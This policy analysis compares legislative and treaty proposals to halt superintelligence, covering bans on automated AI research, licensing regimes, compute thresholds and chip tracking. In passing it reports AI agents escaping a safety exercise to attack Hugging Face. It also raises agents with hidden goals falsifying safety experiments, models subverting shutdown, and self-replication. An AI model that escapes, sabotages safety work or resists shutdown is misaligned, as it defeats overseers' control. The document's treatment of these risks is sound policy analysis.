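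In practice, a cautious company would probably test for all four skills throughout training and stop if any of them improved. Breaking the rules on precautions is also an offence, even if no skill improves.

### The ban on automated AI research

Section 6 requires the Home Secretary to specify automated AI research and development as an accelerant. The draft defines this as the objective of enabling AI systems to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy". This research includes choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, generating training data, changing how a system receives rewards, and designing specialised chips.

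Under section 14, intentionally engaging in this work is an offence with the same maximum penalties as building a superintelligence. The work also counts as facilitating superintelligence under section 7(2), so a single project could lead to charges under both sections. Because the definition refers to an objective, working towards automated research would probably be an offence even if the attempt failed.

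A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before "each material stage" of directing or designing the work. An AI system could therefore legally do nearly all of a research project, as long as a person approved each stage in advance.

In 2024, international scientists proposed a similar rule that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that it was unclear what would count as meaningful approval. ControlAI's draft specifies when a person must approve the work but does not require that person to understand it.

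For the four skills, section 5 disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". Section 6 has no such words, which may be an oversight. An engineer who approved forty experiments in a minute would arguably satisfy section 6. A prosecutor could ask the court to read the stricter standard into section 6, and the defence would reply that ControlAI wrote that standard into section 5 but left it out of section 6.

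### Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures

Anthropic's own figures for 2026 show how much depends on the timing of approval. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, the company reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code accepted into its shared software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The 26% is only a rough guide because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

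If Anthropic did all of this in Britain, where the bill would apply, the 80% figure would not establish an offence. Writing code for AI systems is part of developing them, and 80% is substantial, but if an engineer decides what to build and how, and Claude writes the code, a person has specified the design and method in advance. It would be different if Claude chose the method and an engineer looked at it only when the code was ready to merge, because the approval would then come after the work. It might still come before the next "stage", a term the draft does not define.

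The 26% figure comes closer. A system that leads a piece of research presumably influences its methods, so the first condition is probably met. The second depends on what the supervisors do. Claude might run experiments from Friday night until Monday, choosing each one after reading the results of the last. If each choice is a material stage, someone has to approve every one, and an engineer who watches the log and steps in when something looks wrong has not done so. If the engineer approved a plan on Friday that covered all the likely follow-ups, the company has a reasonable defence. Anthropic's figure measures who leads the work, so it cannot show which kind of supervision is closer to what happens.

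OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September, describes an "automated research intern" that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI stressed that people still set its research priorities, but section 6 would require more, because it covers designs and methods as well as agendas. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Intervening during a task is not the same as approving it in advance, and nobody intervened in the remaining tasks.

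OpenAI's plans would be better evidence for a prosecutor than any of these percentages. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pursuing that aim in Britain would probably already be an offence, unless people approved every material stage of the automated researcher's work.

The bill would therefore limit how fast AI research moves more than how much of it AI systems do. These systems could continue doing research, but they would often have to wait for a person.

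### Self-improvement, escape and safety cases in ControlAI's earlier plans

ControlAI's regulator brief is stricter. Its list of forbidden capabilities includes a rule that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", with no exception for human approval. Under that rule, Claude could not write Anthropic's training code. However, the brief's summary of the regulator's powers mentions only "autonomous self-improvement", which is much closer to the UK bill, so a legislature using the brief would have to choose between the two versions.

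*A Narrow Path* would ban AI from playing a major role in improving AI, but would allow trivial help, such as correcting typing errors. A model that writes 80% of a company's code plays a major role.

The brief's rule on escape covers a system's ability to leave its designated environment or reach outside systems and networks. OpenAI's agents did this in July, so under the rule a regulator could have acted against the company without showing that the agents were superintelligent or had caused serious damage. The rule can apply even to access the developer has authorised, if the regulator considers its extent unsafe. Many AI products already browse the web and operate other software, and the rule would let a regulator decide how much of this to allow.

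The UK bill has no separate rule on escape, so a breakout would matter mainly as evidence that a model was good at hacking. The brief also mentions unauthorised replication among the regulator's concerns, but does not include it in the list of forbidden capabilities. The escape rule would presumably apply to a model that copied itself onto someone else's computers, but it might not apply to one that made extra copies inside its developer's own data centre.

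The rule on "unbounded" AI forbids developing or deploying a system without a safety case, which here means a robust argument that the system won't use the capabilities of concern. This puts the burden of proof on the developer rather than the regulator, and the developer must meet it before development starts. Because companies often learn what a model can do only after training it, an early safety case would have to rely on predictions, or on precautions such as keeping the model isolated.

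This could be the broadest ban in the brief. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that no one can be certain how an AI would act in situations that differ from its training. If that is right, no large language model could pass if the regulator demanded a rigorous argument. Most could pass if the regulator accepted evidence from tests.

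All of these prohibitions would apply to models of any size, including those too small to need a licence.

### The dispute over AIs improving AIs

When ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path* online, one reader replied that the ban on AIs improving other AIs was not worth including, because the plan's other conditions already covered most of the ways a dangerous system could arise. The reader saw two remaining dangers: accidental runaway improvement, which the reader considered controversial, and malicious groups using AI to build dangerous models faster, which the reader thought other measures could deal with better.

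The critic also thought companies would fiercely resist the rule because it interfered with their basic work, and would exploit the unclear line between major and minor help. For example, programmers often let an assistant write a function and then edit it themselves, and it was unclear how much of this would be allowed. The critic expected any version of the rule to be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful, and preferred a plan that burdened developers less.

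One of the plan's authors answered that the rule applied only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation. Software that people write would be exempt, so the rule would affect only a very small part of AI activity. The critic asked whether this definition would still include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, since optimisation sets their parameters too, and said that the rule was still fairly onerous if it did.

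The critic was right about this. The definition protects ordinary programmers, because a handwritten script that tries different settings for a model is not a found system. But it does not protect the AI companies, which the critic expected to object, because their main products are all found systems.

The case for the rule has become stronger since 2024, because runaway improvement is harder to dismiss now that one leading company reports that AI leads a quarter of its research. But the rule would also restrict much more research than it would have in 2024. Defining a "major role" has become less of a problem, at least for the biggest companies, because they could hardly claim that AI plays a minor one.

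The approval test in the UK bill is a better answer to the critic than the definition of found systems. It would let companies keep most of the benefit of AI assistance, though they would lose some speed. But it offers less protection, especially if people approve work they have not understood.

### Research that MIRI would restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's team, also proposes to stop people from doing research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

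The first kind of research includes work on better AI algorithms, which would gradually weaken the agreement's limit on the computing power used in a training run.

The restriction on the second kind protects inspections. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors have a good chance of finding. If someone discovered how to train a comparable model on ordinary office computers, inspectors would not know where to look. Research into such a method would presumably be illegal under the agreement, even if nobody used it to train anything dangerous.

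States would enforce the restrictions through legal bans, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. This would be difficult because a few mathematicians can do restricted research without using the conspicuous amount of electricity that a large training run needs. MIRI's team describes the restrictions as narrowly targeted, but they could also hold back medical models, because a more efficient way to train a superintelligence might also work for those models.

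The UK bill is much more lenient towards human researchers. Someone in Britain who discovered a better training method by hand would not be automating anything, so to convict them, a prosecutor would have to show that the work was aimed at superintelligence or one of the four skills, or that they were reckless about where it might lead.

None of these restrictions would apply to a country before it joined the agreement. A government could pass similar restrictions earlier, but MIRI's team expects countries acting alone to achieve little. It estimates that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A national ban on algorithm research might achieve even less, because researchers can easily take their ideas abroad.

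The case for one country to ban automated AI research before a treaty is stronger. MIRI's team wants to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, and acknowledges that further advances could make its proposed agreement less effective. If negotiations take years, the treaty could arrive too late. A ban in the United States could give negotiators more time, even if it lasted only until competitors caught up.

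### Safeguards and incentives instead of a ban

Some researchers who worry about automated AI research would allow it under certain conditions. Clymer and colleagues held a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. The group proposed two thresholds and the safeguards developers should have in place before reaching each one.

A company crosses the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether giving up the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then, the company should thoroughly understand how its AI systems are trained and tested, and should have tools to detect agents that misuse its computers, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. Anthropic's figures do not show whether it has crossed this threshold,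 because the share of code an AI writes is a poor measure of how much work would get done without it.

The second, much more alarming threshold applies when AI agents could quickly improve, perhaps within a year, enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would need help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Before this point, companies should be ready to tell their governments promptly about catastrophic risks, and to protect their software from thieves and from AI systems that might try to copy it out. Clymer and colleagues note that AI may never reach this threshold.

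They call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and the proposal doesn't oblige any company to stop. This makes it much weaker than the UK bill as a way of preventing superintelligence. But it is more demanding in one respect, because the group wants developers to understand the work as well as know the facts about it. The group worries that AI agents with hidden goals could falsify safety experiments or insert faults into code. A legislature could add this requirement to ControlAI's approval test by requiring the person who approves each stage to understand it, which would make it harder to approve forty experiments in a minute.

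The group also estimated that most safety practices take over two years to prepare. A company that started when the paper came out in 2025 would not be ready until 2027 at the earliest.

IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes a policy with a trigger, which it calls "pacing". The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as new applications of existing AI or research to make further automation safer. The company could presumably refuse, and one that thought it was about to overtake its rivals might need a very large incentive to agree.

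## Licences for developers, data centres and applications

Unlike a ban, a licence requirement allows an activity once the applicant has satisfied a regulator that it meets certain conditions. Airlines and drug companies already work under such requirements.

The difference affects who has to prove what. Under the UK bill, a prosecutor must show that a company was working towards superintelligence or one of its precursors, or that it recklessly ignored the risk. Under a licensing law, it would be illegal for a company to start a large training run without permission, even if the model turned out to be harmless. The regulator could also refuse permission because the company's evidence was poor, without proving that the model was dangerous.

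Under a licensing system, companies would learn whether a project was allowed before spending money on it. But a licence permits work to continue, so licensing can halt superintelligence only if the conditions are strict enough that the most dangerous projects fail them.

*The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalogue of policy options, points out that a government can license either organisations or specific training runs. A licensed organisation could train one model after another, while a company that needed a licence for each run would have to apply every time.

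### The three licences in ControlAI's brief

| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers planning a run above 10^25 FLOP | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut down a system that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP/s | Hardware tracking and checks on customers |
| Application | Developers building products on a licensed model | Continued compliance with the safety rules when they modify the model |

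ControlAI's country-neutral brief makes a training licence conditional on a plan that matches the promises companies made at the Seoul summit. It does not specify whether a developer needs a new licence for each run, how quickly the regulator must decide, or what happens to models trained before the law takes effect. Many existing models are above the threshold, so a legislature would have to settle this last point early.

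A large developer would need a safety case as well as a risk plan, because the brief's rule on unbounded AI applies to models of every size. The brief does not name a reviewer for the safety case, though presumably the regulator would review it. A drafting error in ControlAI's American version of the brief reverses the requirement, forbidding developers from developing a system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made".

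The compute licence applies to whoever operates the hardware. If a developer rents chips for a large run without a training licence, the cloud provider may notice when it checks its customer, and it could lose its own licence by allowing the run. This gives the regulator a second chance to catch an illegal run.

Many more companies would need an application licence, because most businesses that sell AI products build them on someone else's model. Approval is automatic if the application doesn't significantly increase the model's capabilities. A travel agency that used a licensed model to answer customers' questions would probably qualify, while a company that trained the same model further to design chemicals might not. The American version is stricter, because applicants must declare the purpose and economic sector, and approval is automatic only if the application is also substantially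 similar to one already licensed. Applicants in sectors such as medicine would still need any approvals specific to their sector. ControlAI wants to stop companies from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for just one narrow use.

Someone has to decide whether an upgrade is significant before approval can be automatic. Applicants have an obvious reason to call every upgrade minor, but if the regulator decides instead, it has to look at each application, and approval is no longer really automatic.

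In the country-neutral version, a developer that breaks one of the brief's four prohibitions can lose its licences. The regulator can also delete the developer's AI systems and pursue a criminal case. The brief does not set the same penalties for a developer that ignores the risk plan it used to obtain its licence, and a legislature would probably want to add them.

*A Narrow Path* also proposes a licensing regime, run by independent national regulators who could revoke a licence permanently. The regulators would have to ensure that developers deployed a system only if it had a valid safety case.

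### Aguirre's tiers

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as more centralised than his own plan and more reliant on outright prohibitions. He would endorse it, but thinks it would take even more political will. His licences become stricter as systems become more dangerous, with tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence, the three properties in his definition of AGI. The *Appendixes* give the details.

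| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limited risk of major harm, plus required features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
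| 4 | Any model that also exceeds the compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Aguirre put GPT-4 in tier 1 because he considered it strong only in generality. Recent AI agents can work for days without supervision and do some expert work, so the best of them probably belong in tier 3. Nobody can yet give a trustworthy guarantee for such a system, which means tier 3 would work as a ban for now. The ban would end for any developer that met the conditions, without a new law.

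A company has to know its tier before it starts training, when it can only guess what the model will be able to do. It might register a project as tier 2 and then find that the model is strong in all three properties and needed tier 3 approval before training. The appendix doesn't cover this case. A cautious company would apply for approval when in doubt.

Developers would write the safety cases, and independent groups and government agencies would audit them. In tier 2, the auditors would attack the model to find its weaknesses, both with and without access to its internal workings. National authorities would have to approve the results in every country where people could use the model. A country with no large AI companies could therefore use licensing to keep a foreign model out of its market, even if it had no control over the model's training. Enforcing that might be difficult. Keep the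 Future Human criticises the European Union's AI Act for having little power over companies based in the United States.

In Aguirre's example of how the United States could begin, a stage called "oversight and licensing" would start within about a year. Its measures are more modest than the tiers. Companies would register large training runs in a government database, and operators of large chip clusters would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing. Officials would not review safety cases in that first year.

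### Strict liability while governments write the rules

Full regulation would take longer. Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. In the meantime, he would raise developers' legal liability, which a legislature can do without first writing detailed technical standards.

By default, liability in the United States depends on showing that somebody was at fault. This is hard with AI, because several companies may have contributed to a system that none of them fully understands. For systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, Aguirre would make liability strict, as it already is for explosives and wild animals, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several, so all the companies responsible would be liable and would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives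 and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the worst cases would be crimes.

A company could return to ordinary liability by claiming one of five exemptions, known as safe harbours:

- The model uses at most a tenth of the computing power that the caps allow.
- It is weak, roughly meaning below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and limited range of tasks.
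- It is passive, so it can do very little without direct human involvement.
- It comes with a guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

For the first of these, credible estimates of the computing power are enough. For the others, the company has to write a safety case and get it approved by a government agency or an auditor accredited by one. This is somewhat like an optional licence, because a company could go ahead without approval but would risk the whole business if something went wrong.

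That bet might still appeal to a start-up with few assets to lose. And if a system killed most of humanity, no court would be left to award damages. Keep the Future Human treats liability as a stopgap, accepting that it is not ultimately the right way to prevent large-scale risks. Judges could also order a company to stop dangerous work before it caused any harm. Once regulation was in place, complying with it would become the safe harbour.

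A country could adopt both liability and licensing before there is a treaty. Aguirre thinks a national ban on superintelligence is easy to escape by moving abroad, but expects that individual countries can manage many of the less extreme systems alone.

### Why the UK bill has no licences

ControlAI asked for the same three licences in the 2025 British version of the brief, but its draft UK bill, a year later, includes none. A company could begin a training run of any size without permission, as long as it took the precautions the bill requires and did not commit any of the offences it sets out.

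This would save companies paperwork but leave them with more legal risk, because a developer that was unsure whether a project was legal could not apply for a ruling. The nearest substitute is section 23, which requires the Home Secretary to set up a scheme for companies to report accidental or unintended results without being deterred by fear of prosecution. To benefit, they would have to show that they had taken prescribed measures to avoid committing an offence. The scheme would cover only results that had already occurred, so a company could not use it to find out whether a planned project was legal.

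ControlAI does not appear to have explained the change publicly. Its description of the bill covers the ban, the precursors and the negotiations, but does not mention licences. Its *Campaign Statement* asks supporters to demand a "surgical" AI bill, and a new system of applications and reviews would be hard to describe that way. The cost of a licensing authority may also be a reason, because a private member's bill that needs significant public spending cannot get through the Commons without the government's cooperation.

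The closest thing to a stated reason is in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI. The paper argues that a country acting alone should ban superintelligence but not precursors. Computing power and existing AI systems are useful to armies, scientists and businesses, so a country that gave them up alone would weaken itself. The paper would restrict precursors through international agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined. National licences for all large training runs would fit badly with this view, because most of the burden would fall on precursors.

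But the argument is about banning new data centres in the United States, and a licence is much milder than a ban. It also doesn't explain why ControlAI kept the ban on automated AI research and the precautions against dangerous skills in the bill, since both restrict precursors only in Britain.

### Review after a pause, and monitoring

The Sanders–Casar bill would first pause advanced AI development, then require federal approval for advanced systems. This approval would amount to a licence. In a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar complained that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", which usually needs a permit before it opens.

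According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new federal agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. A company whose model failed a review might therefore be able to fix it and submit it again. Researchers cannot always tell whether they have removed a capability or only hidden it, so the reviewers would need a good test to tell the difference.

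MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow some training below its ban threshold, provided that officials monitor it. Monitoring is a way to check that a company is staying within the limit, but unlike a licence, it does not require the company to justify the project first. PauseAI would have an international agency approve training runs, so its proposal has no national licence that a country could introduce early.

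### One mid-sized model under each plan

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on rented chips and sell it as an office assistant that can carry out long projects by itself.

Under the regulator brief, the company needs a training licence and a safety case before it starts, and its cloud provider needs a compute licence. The office product then needs an application licence, which is automatic if the product adds no significant capability.

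Aguirre's plan would require little of the company at first. The company would register the run, and it could probably avoid strict liability by submitting an estimate of the run's computing power. The run is well below 10^26 FLOP, the highest threshold a legislature could set for that exemption, although the company would also have to keep within a limit on how fast it ran the model. The tiers, which come in the law's next stage, would be much stricter. An assistant that is general and autonomous is already in tier 2, and if it also matched human experts it would be in tier 3, where the company would need approval before training. The same model could therefore go from one of the plan's lightest requirements to its strictest licence just because the tiers had taken effect.

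Under the UK bill, the company could start as soon as it had filtered its training data and taken the other precautions. The difficulty would come later, because a good office assistant can place orders and manage budgets, which is close to the bill's definition of acquiring money. If tests showed a marked improvement at this, the company would have to decide for itself whether to stop, and a court might later disagree.

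Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company would have to wait if its model counted as advanced AI. Whether it does depends on the definition in the full text, because the sponsors' first summary gives no threshold. The MIRI agreement would ban the run, which is 30 times the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Under PauseAI's 2024 wording, the company could not train the model if it would be more powerful than GPT-4.

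### Would licences concentrate power?

Most of these schemes would be easier for rich companies to comply with than for poor ones. The free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity argues in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* that licences would be little burden to OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for them, because the company was already established and had billions of dollars behind it. The group says compliance costs would discourage newcomers and leave the industry with fewer companies. *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025) makes a similar complaint about *A Narrow Path*, finding "a lack of equity" in its licensing framework.

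*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) took the objection much further. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, was responding to an earlier proposal to license advanced models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that a pen is. To satisfy a regulator, a company would have to keep the full model to itself and sell the public a restricted service. Its staff could still use the full model to build better ones, which would widen the gap between them and everyone else. Newcomers would need a licensing board's permission to catch up. Howard thought this board might become the most powerful group in the world, and so an obvious target for companies that wanted to control it.

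He preferred to let anyone develop AI and to regulate how people use it, especially in risky fields such as medicine. He thought developing a model was not harmful, because a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it.

The July incident seriously weakens this last claim. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped during a safety exercise. Rules about hospitals or other customers would not have helped, because the harm came from the developer's own testing, though Howard could reply that OpenAI was using the models when it tested them. Howard's advice not to hurry also looks weaker now. He cited an estimate that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 was below 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the research that AI systems now do at Anthropic and OpenAI.

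Howard's point about newcomers is stronger, because a fixed threshold will catch smaller companies over time. Supporters of licences can answer that the thresholds exempt small companies at first. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million, and a company with that much to spend can afford to apply for a licence. But *Keep the Future Human* cites a study in which the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $17 million five years later.

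Regulators can also reduce the burden on small applicants. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, considers an applicant's finances and limits the inspectors' time it assigns, so that its charges don't become excessive. This might work for AI too, though few small companies compete in nuclear power. ControlAI's American brief proposes funding the regulator through fees, as with the US drug regulator, and large fixed fees would add to that burden.

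Models that anyone can download are the hardest case for licensing. Howard sees them as the best protection against a few companies gaining too much power, but agrees that they can never offer the same safety guarantees as closed models, because anyone can retrain them. Aguirre accepts this too, and would therefore give downloadable models no exemption. Reviewers would have to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. Under his rules, companies could probably publish weak or narrow models but not the most capable general ones. Those who would lose out include many of the independent researchers who look for faults in AI systems.

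Howard's worst case, however, is a company that keeps extending its lead until it is stronger than any state. These plans combine licences with a limit that no licence can lift, at least until the law or an international agreement changes. If the limit held, the leading companies would have to stop there, and others could catch up. A licensing system without such a limit would be much more open to his objection.

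## Limits on computing power and the tracking of chips

Most of these plans set a limit on computing power that no licence can lift. A legislature can write this limit as a number, and a developer can work out before a training run whether the run will exceed it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's team writes that it would rather limit what a trained system can do, but settles for computing power because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

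The thresholds in the proposed bans differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *Taking control* (2023), a companion to Miotti's draft treaty, recommended a worldwide ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's team chose the same figure in 2025. Aguirre's cap is 10^27 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, lists one by Miotti and colleagues, apparently *A Narrow Path*, that also has a ban at 10^27.

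| Plan | Threshold | What happens above it | Before a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator brief | 10^25 FLOP in training | Training licence | Yes |
| Regulator brief | 10^17 FLOP/s in a data centre | Compute licence | Yes |
| *A Narrow Path*, as Koopmanschap and Barten list it | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | Regulation | Unclear |
| *A Narrow Path*, as Koopmanschap and Barten list it | 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s | Ban | Unclear |
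| Aguirre's plan | 10^25 FLOP in training | Registration and reporting | Yes |
| Aguirre's plan | 10^18 FLOP/s | Reporting, and regular remote permission to keep computing | Yes |
| Aguirre's plan | At most 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s | Loss of one exemption from strict liability | Yes |
| Aguirre's plan | 10^27 FLOP in training | Ban | Yes, as a pause that the US government asks for |
| Aguirre's plan | 10^20 FLOP/s in running a model | Ban | Unclear, since the US pause covers only training |
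| MIRI agreement | 10^22 FLOP in training | Approval and monitoring | No |
| MIRI agreement | 10^23 FLOP in further training of an existing model | Ban | No |
| MIRI agreement | 10^24 FLOP in training | Ban | No |
| MIRI agreement | 16 H100 chips, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | Chips must be in a declared, monitored facility | No |
| UK bill | No number | Record-keeping by the providers the Home Secretary designates | Yes |
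| Sanders–Casar bill | No number in the sponsors' summaries | Pause, then federal approval | Yes |
| PauseAI's proposal | More powerful than GPT-4 | Pause | Yes |

The strictest thresholds are all in the MIRI agreement, so they would not apply to a country before it joined. Apart from PauseAI's comparison with GPT-4, the only compute ban that clearly comes before a treaty is Aguirre's, at 10^27 FLOP. He noted in 2025 that this was more than anyone had used to train a model.

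### Chips and days

The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, is a common AI chip and a convenient unit of computing power. It performs 990 trillion operations per second at the usual precision, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. The regulator brief's compute licence therefore starts at about 100 H100s, a number that a large university could own. MIRI's team put the price of 16 at around $500,000 in 2025, so 100 would have cost about $3 million.

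The next table shows how long a cluster of each size would take to complete a training run if it worked at full speed throughout.

| Capacity (FLOP/s) | H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 1,000 years |
| 10^17 | 100 | 116 days | 3 years | 158 years |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 16 years |
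| 10^19 | 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 19 months |
| 10^20 | 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 58 days |

Real clusters spend much of their time waiting for data, so MIRI's calculations assume that chips work at half their top speed. They also assume that the chips use less precise numbers, which they can process about twice as fast. These adjustments cancel out, and MIRI's figures almost match the ones given here.

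A good pair of thresholds makes it impractical to exceed the training limit on unmonitored hardware. The regulator brief does this well, because a data centre just small enough to avoid a compute licence would need about three years to reach the level that requires a training licence. MIRI's pair is similar, because an unmonitored cluster would need two years to complete a banned training run.

Aguirre's reporting thresholds leave a bigger gap. A cluster just below the 10^18 FLOP/s threshold could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about four months. The developer would still have to report the run, but officials would be less likely to notice if it didn't.

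Some proposed limits on training compute and cluster speed are poorly matched. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, mentions 10^25 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters as examples of figures that often appear in proposals. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s would pass the training limit in little more than a day, and one with a tenth of the speed would pass it in under two weeks. A government that monitored only clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s would miss most of the places where someone could break the training limit.

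### One run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP

The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's model Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer would need about 58,000 H100 chips working at full speed to complete a run of that size in 100 days.

Under the regulator brief, the run is 50 times the size that requires a training licence. The data centre would also need a compute licence, since it would be more than 500 times the threshold for one.

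Aguirre's plan would allow the run, which uses half the computation his cap permits. The developer would have to register it and could not claim the small-model exemption from strict liability. Once in use, the model could run at up to 10^20 FLOP/s, about the combined speed of 100,000 H100s.

Under Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for *A Narrow Path*, the run would also use half the computation at which the training ban applies. But the figures include a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s on data centres, and a data centre at that limit would take 19 months to complete the run. Few companies would wait that long for a model that rivals could overtake in the meantime, so the limit on speed would probably matter more than the limit on total computation. A developer could try to spread the run over several data centres, and the rule would need to cover that.

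The MIRI agreement would ban a training run the size of Grok 4's, which is 500 times its limit, but it would not require anyone to delete models of that size that existed before it took effect. MIRI's team counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and people can download many of them, so a ban on using them would be unworkable. The agreement instead limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, which is one five-thousandth of the computation used to train a model the size of Grok 4.

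In Britain, ControlAI's bill would require the Home Secretary to specify computing power as a precursor resource, but section 4 sets no limit on it. The size of a training run would not make the run illegal, but a prosecutor could use its size as evidence of what the developer was trying to build or of how obvious the risk was.

PauseAI's 2024 wording would almost certainly rule the run out, and the Sanders–Casar bill would pause it if the model counted as advanced AI.

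As first-phase measures, most of the numerical thresholds would alert a government to a run like this but would not stop it. Under the brief, the regulator could refuse a licence because of the developer's risk plan or safety case, but not because of the run's size.

### What cloud companies would have to record

Governments often don't know who is training which AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* charts the computing power used to train well-known models, but notes that only some of the estimates are reliable because public data is lacking. Several plans would have chip owners keep records, since they can see how much computing power each customer uses.

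Section 12 of the UK bill lets the Home Secretary designate "regulated resource providers", starting with those that have a significant share of the national supply. Each provider must keep a register of its customers' identities, the amount of computing power each receives, and the purpose "so far as is known to the provider". It must show the register to the Home Secretary on request and send in regular returns stating its total capacity, its largest customers' shares and any material changes.

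The wording about purpose is weak because a provider that never asks what its customers are doing can truthfully record that it doesn't know. The draft also does not explicitly require the provider to verify its customers' identities.

The returns have a different problem, because they identify large customers by their share of the provider's capacity. If the government set the share at 10%, a return would include a customer renting 20 chips from a company with 100 but omit one renting 50,000 from a company with a million, even though the latter could complete a 5 × 10^26 run in about four months. The Home Secretary could find the larger customer by asking for the full register, or could perhaps prescribe a much lower proportion for the biggest providers, but a threshold based on an absolute number of chips would be simpler.

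An AI company that owns its data centre counts as a provider because it controls computing power, so it would have to report its total capacity if the Home Secretary designated it. But it has no customers to put in the register, and section 12 does not require it to report how it uses its own chips. The developers most able to build superintelligence could therefore have to record less than other providers.

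Every provider, designated or not, must report any knowledge or suspicion that a customer is using its chips in connection with an offence under the bill. A large run is not in itself an offence, so its size alone would not trigger a report. The Home Secretary must publish guidance on what should make a provider suspicious. That guidance could include the size of a run, which would bring a threshold into British practice without amending the bill.

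The regulator brief goes further, since its compute licence requires know-your-customer checks. In banking, where the term comes from, staff verify a client's identity and look into the source of the money. ControlAI does not specify what a cloud company should check. A developer could still split a training run between cloud companies so that it looked like a small customer to each, unless the regulator compared their records.

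Aguirre would place reporting duties on developers as well as chip owners. Companies would report the total FLOP used to train and run every model above his thresholds, at first as good-faith quarterly estimates. Later, each output of a model would have to carry cryptographic proof of the computing power behind it. This seems excessive for a chatbot that gives billions of answers, but the quarterly estimates would take little effort and give a government far more information than it has now.

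### Registers of chips

Customer records cover only the chips that the authorities know about. To find the rest, several plans would follow chips from the factory.

Tracking advanced AI chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, that only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government could require sellers to report each sale and owners to report each time they move a chip. In a country that imports its chips, as Britain does, officials could start with the importers.

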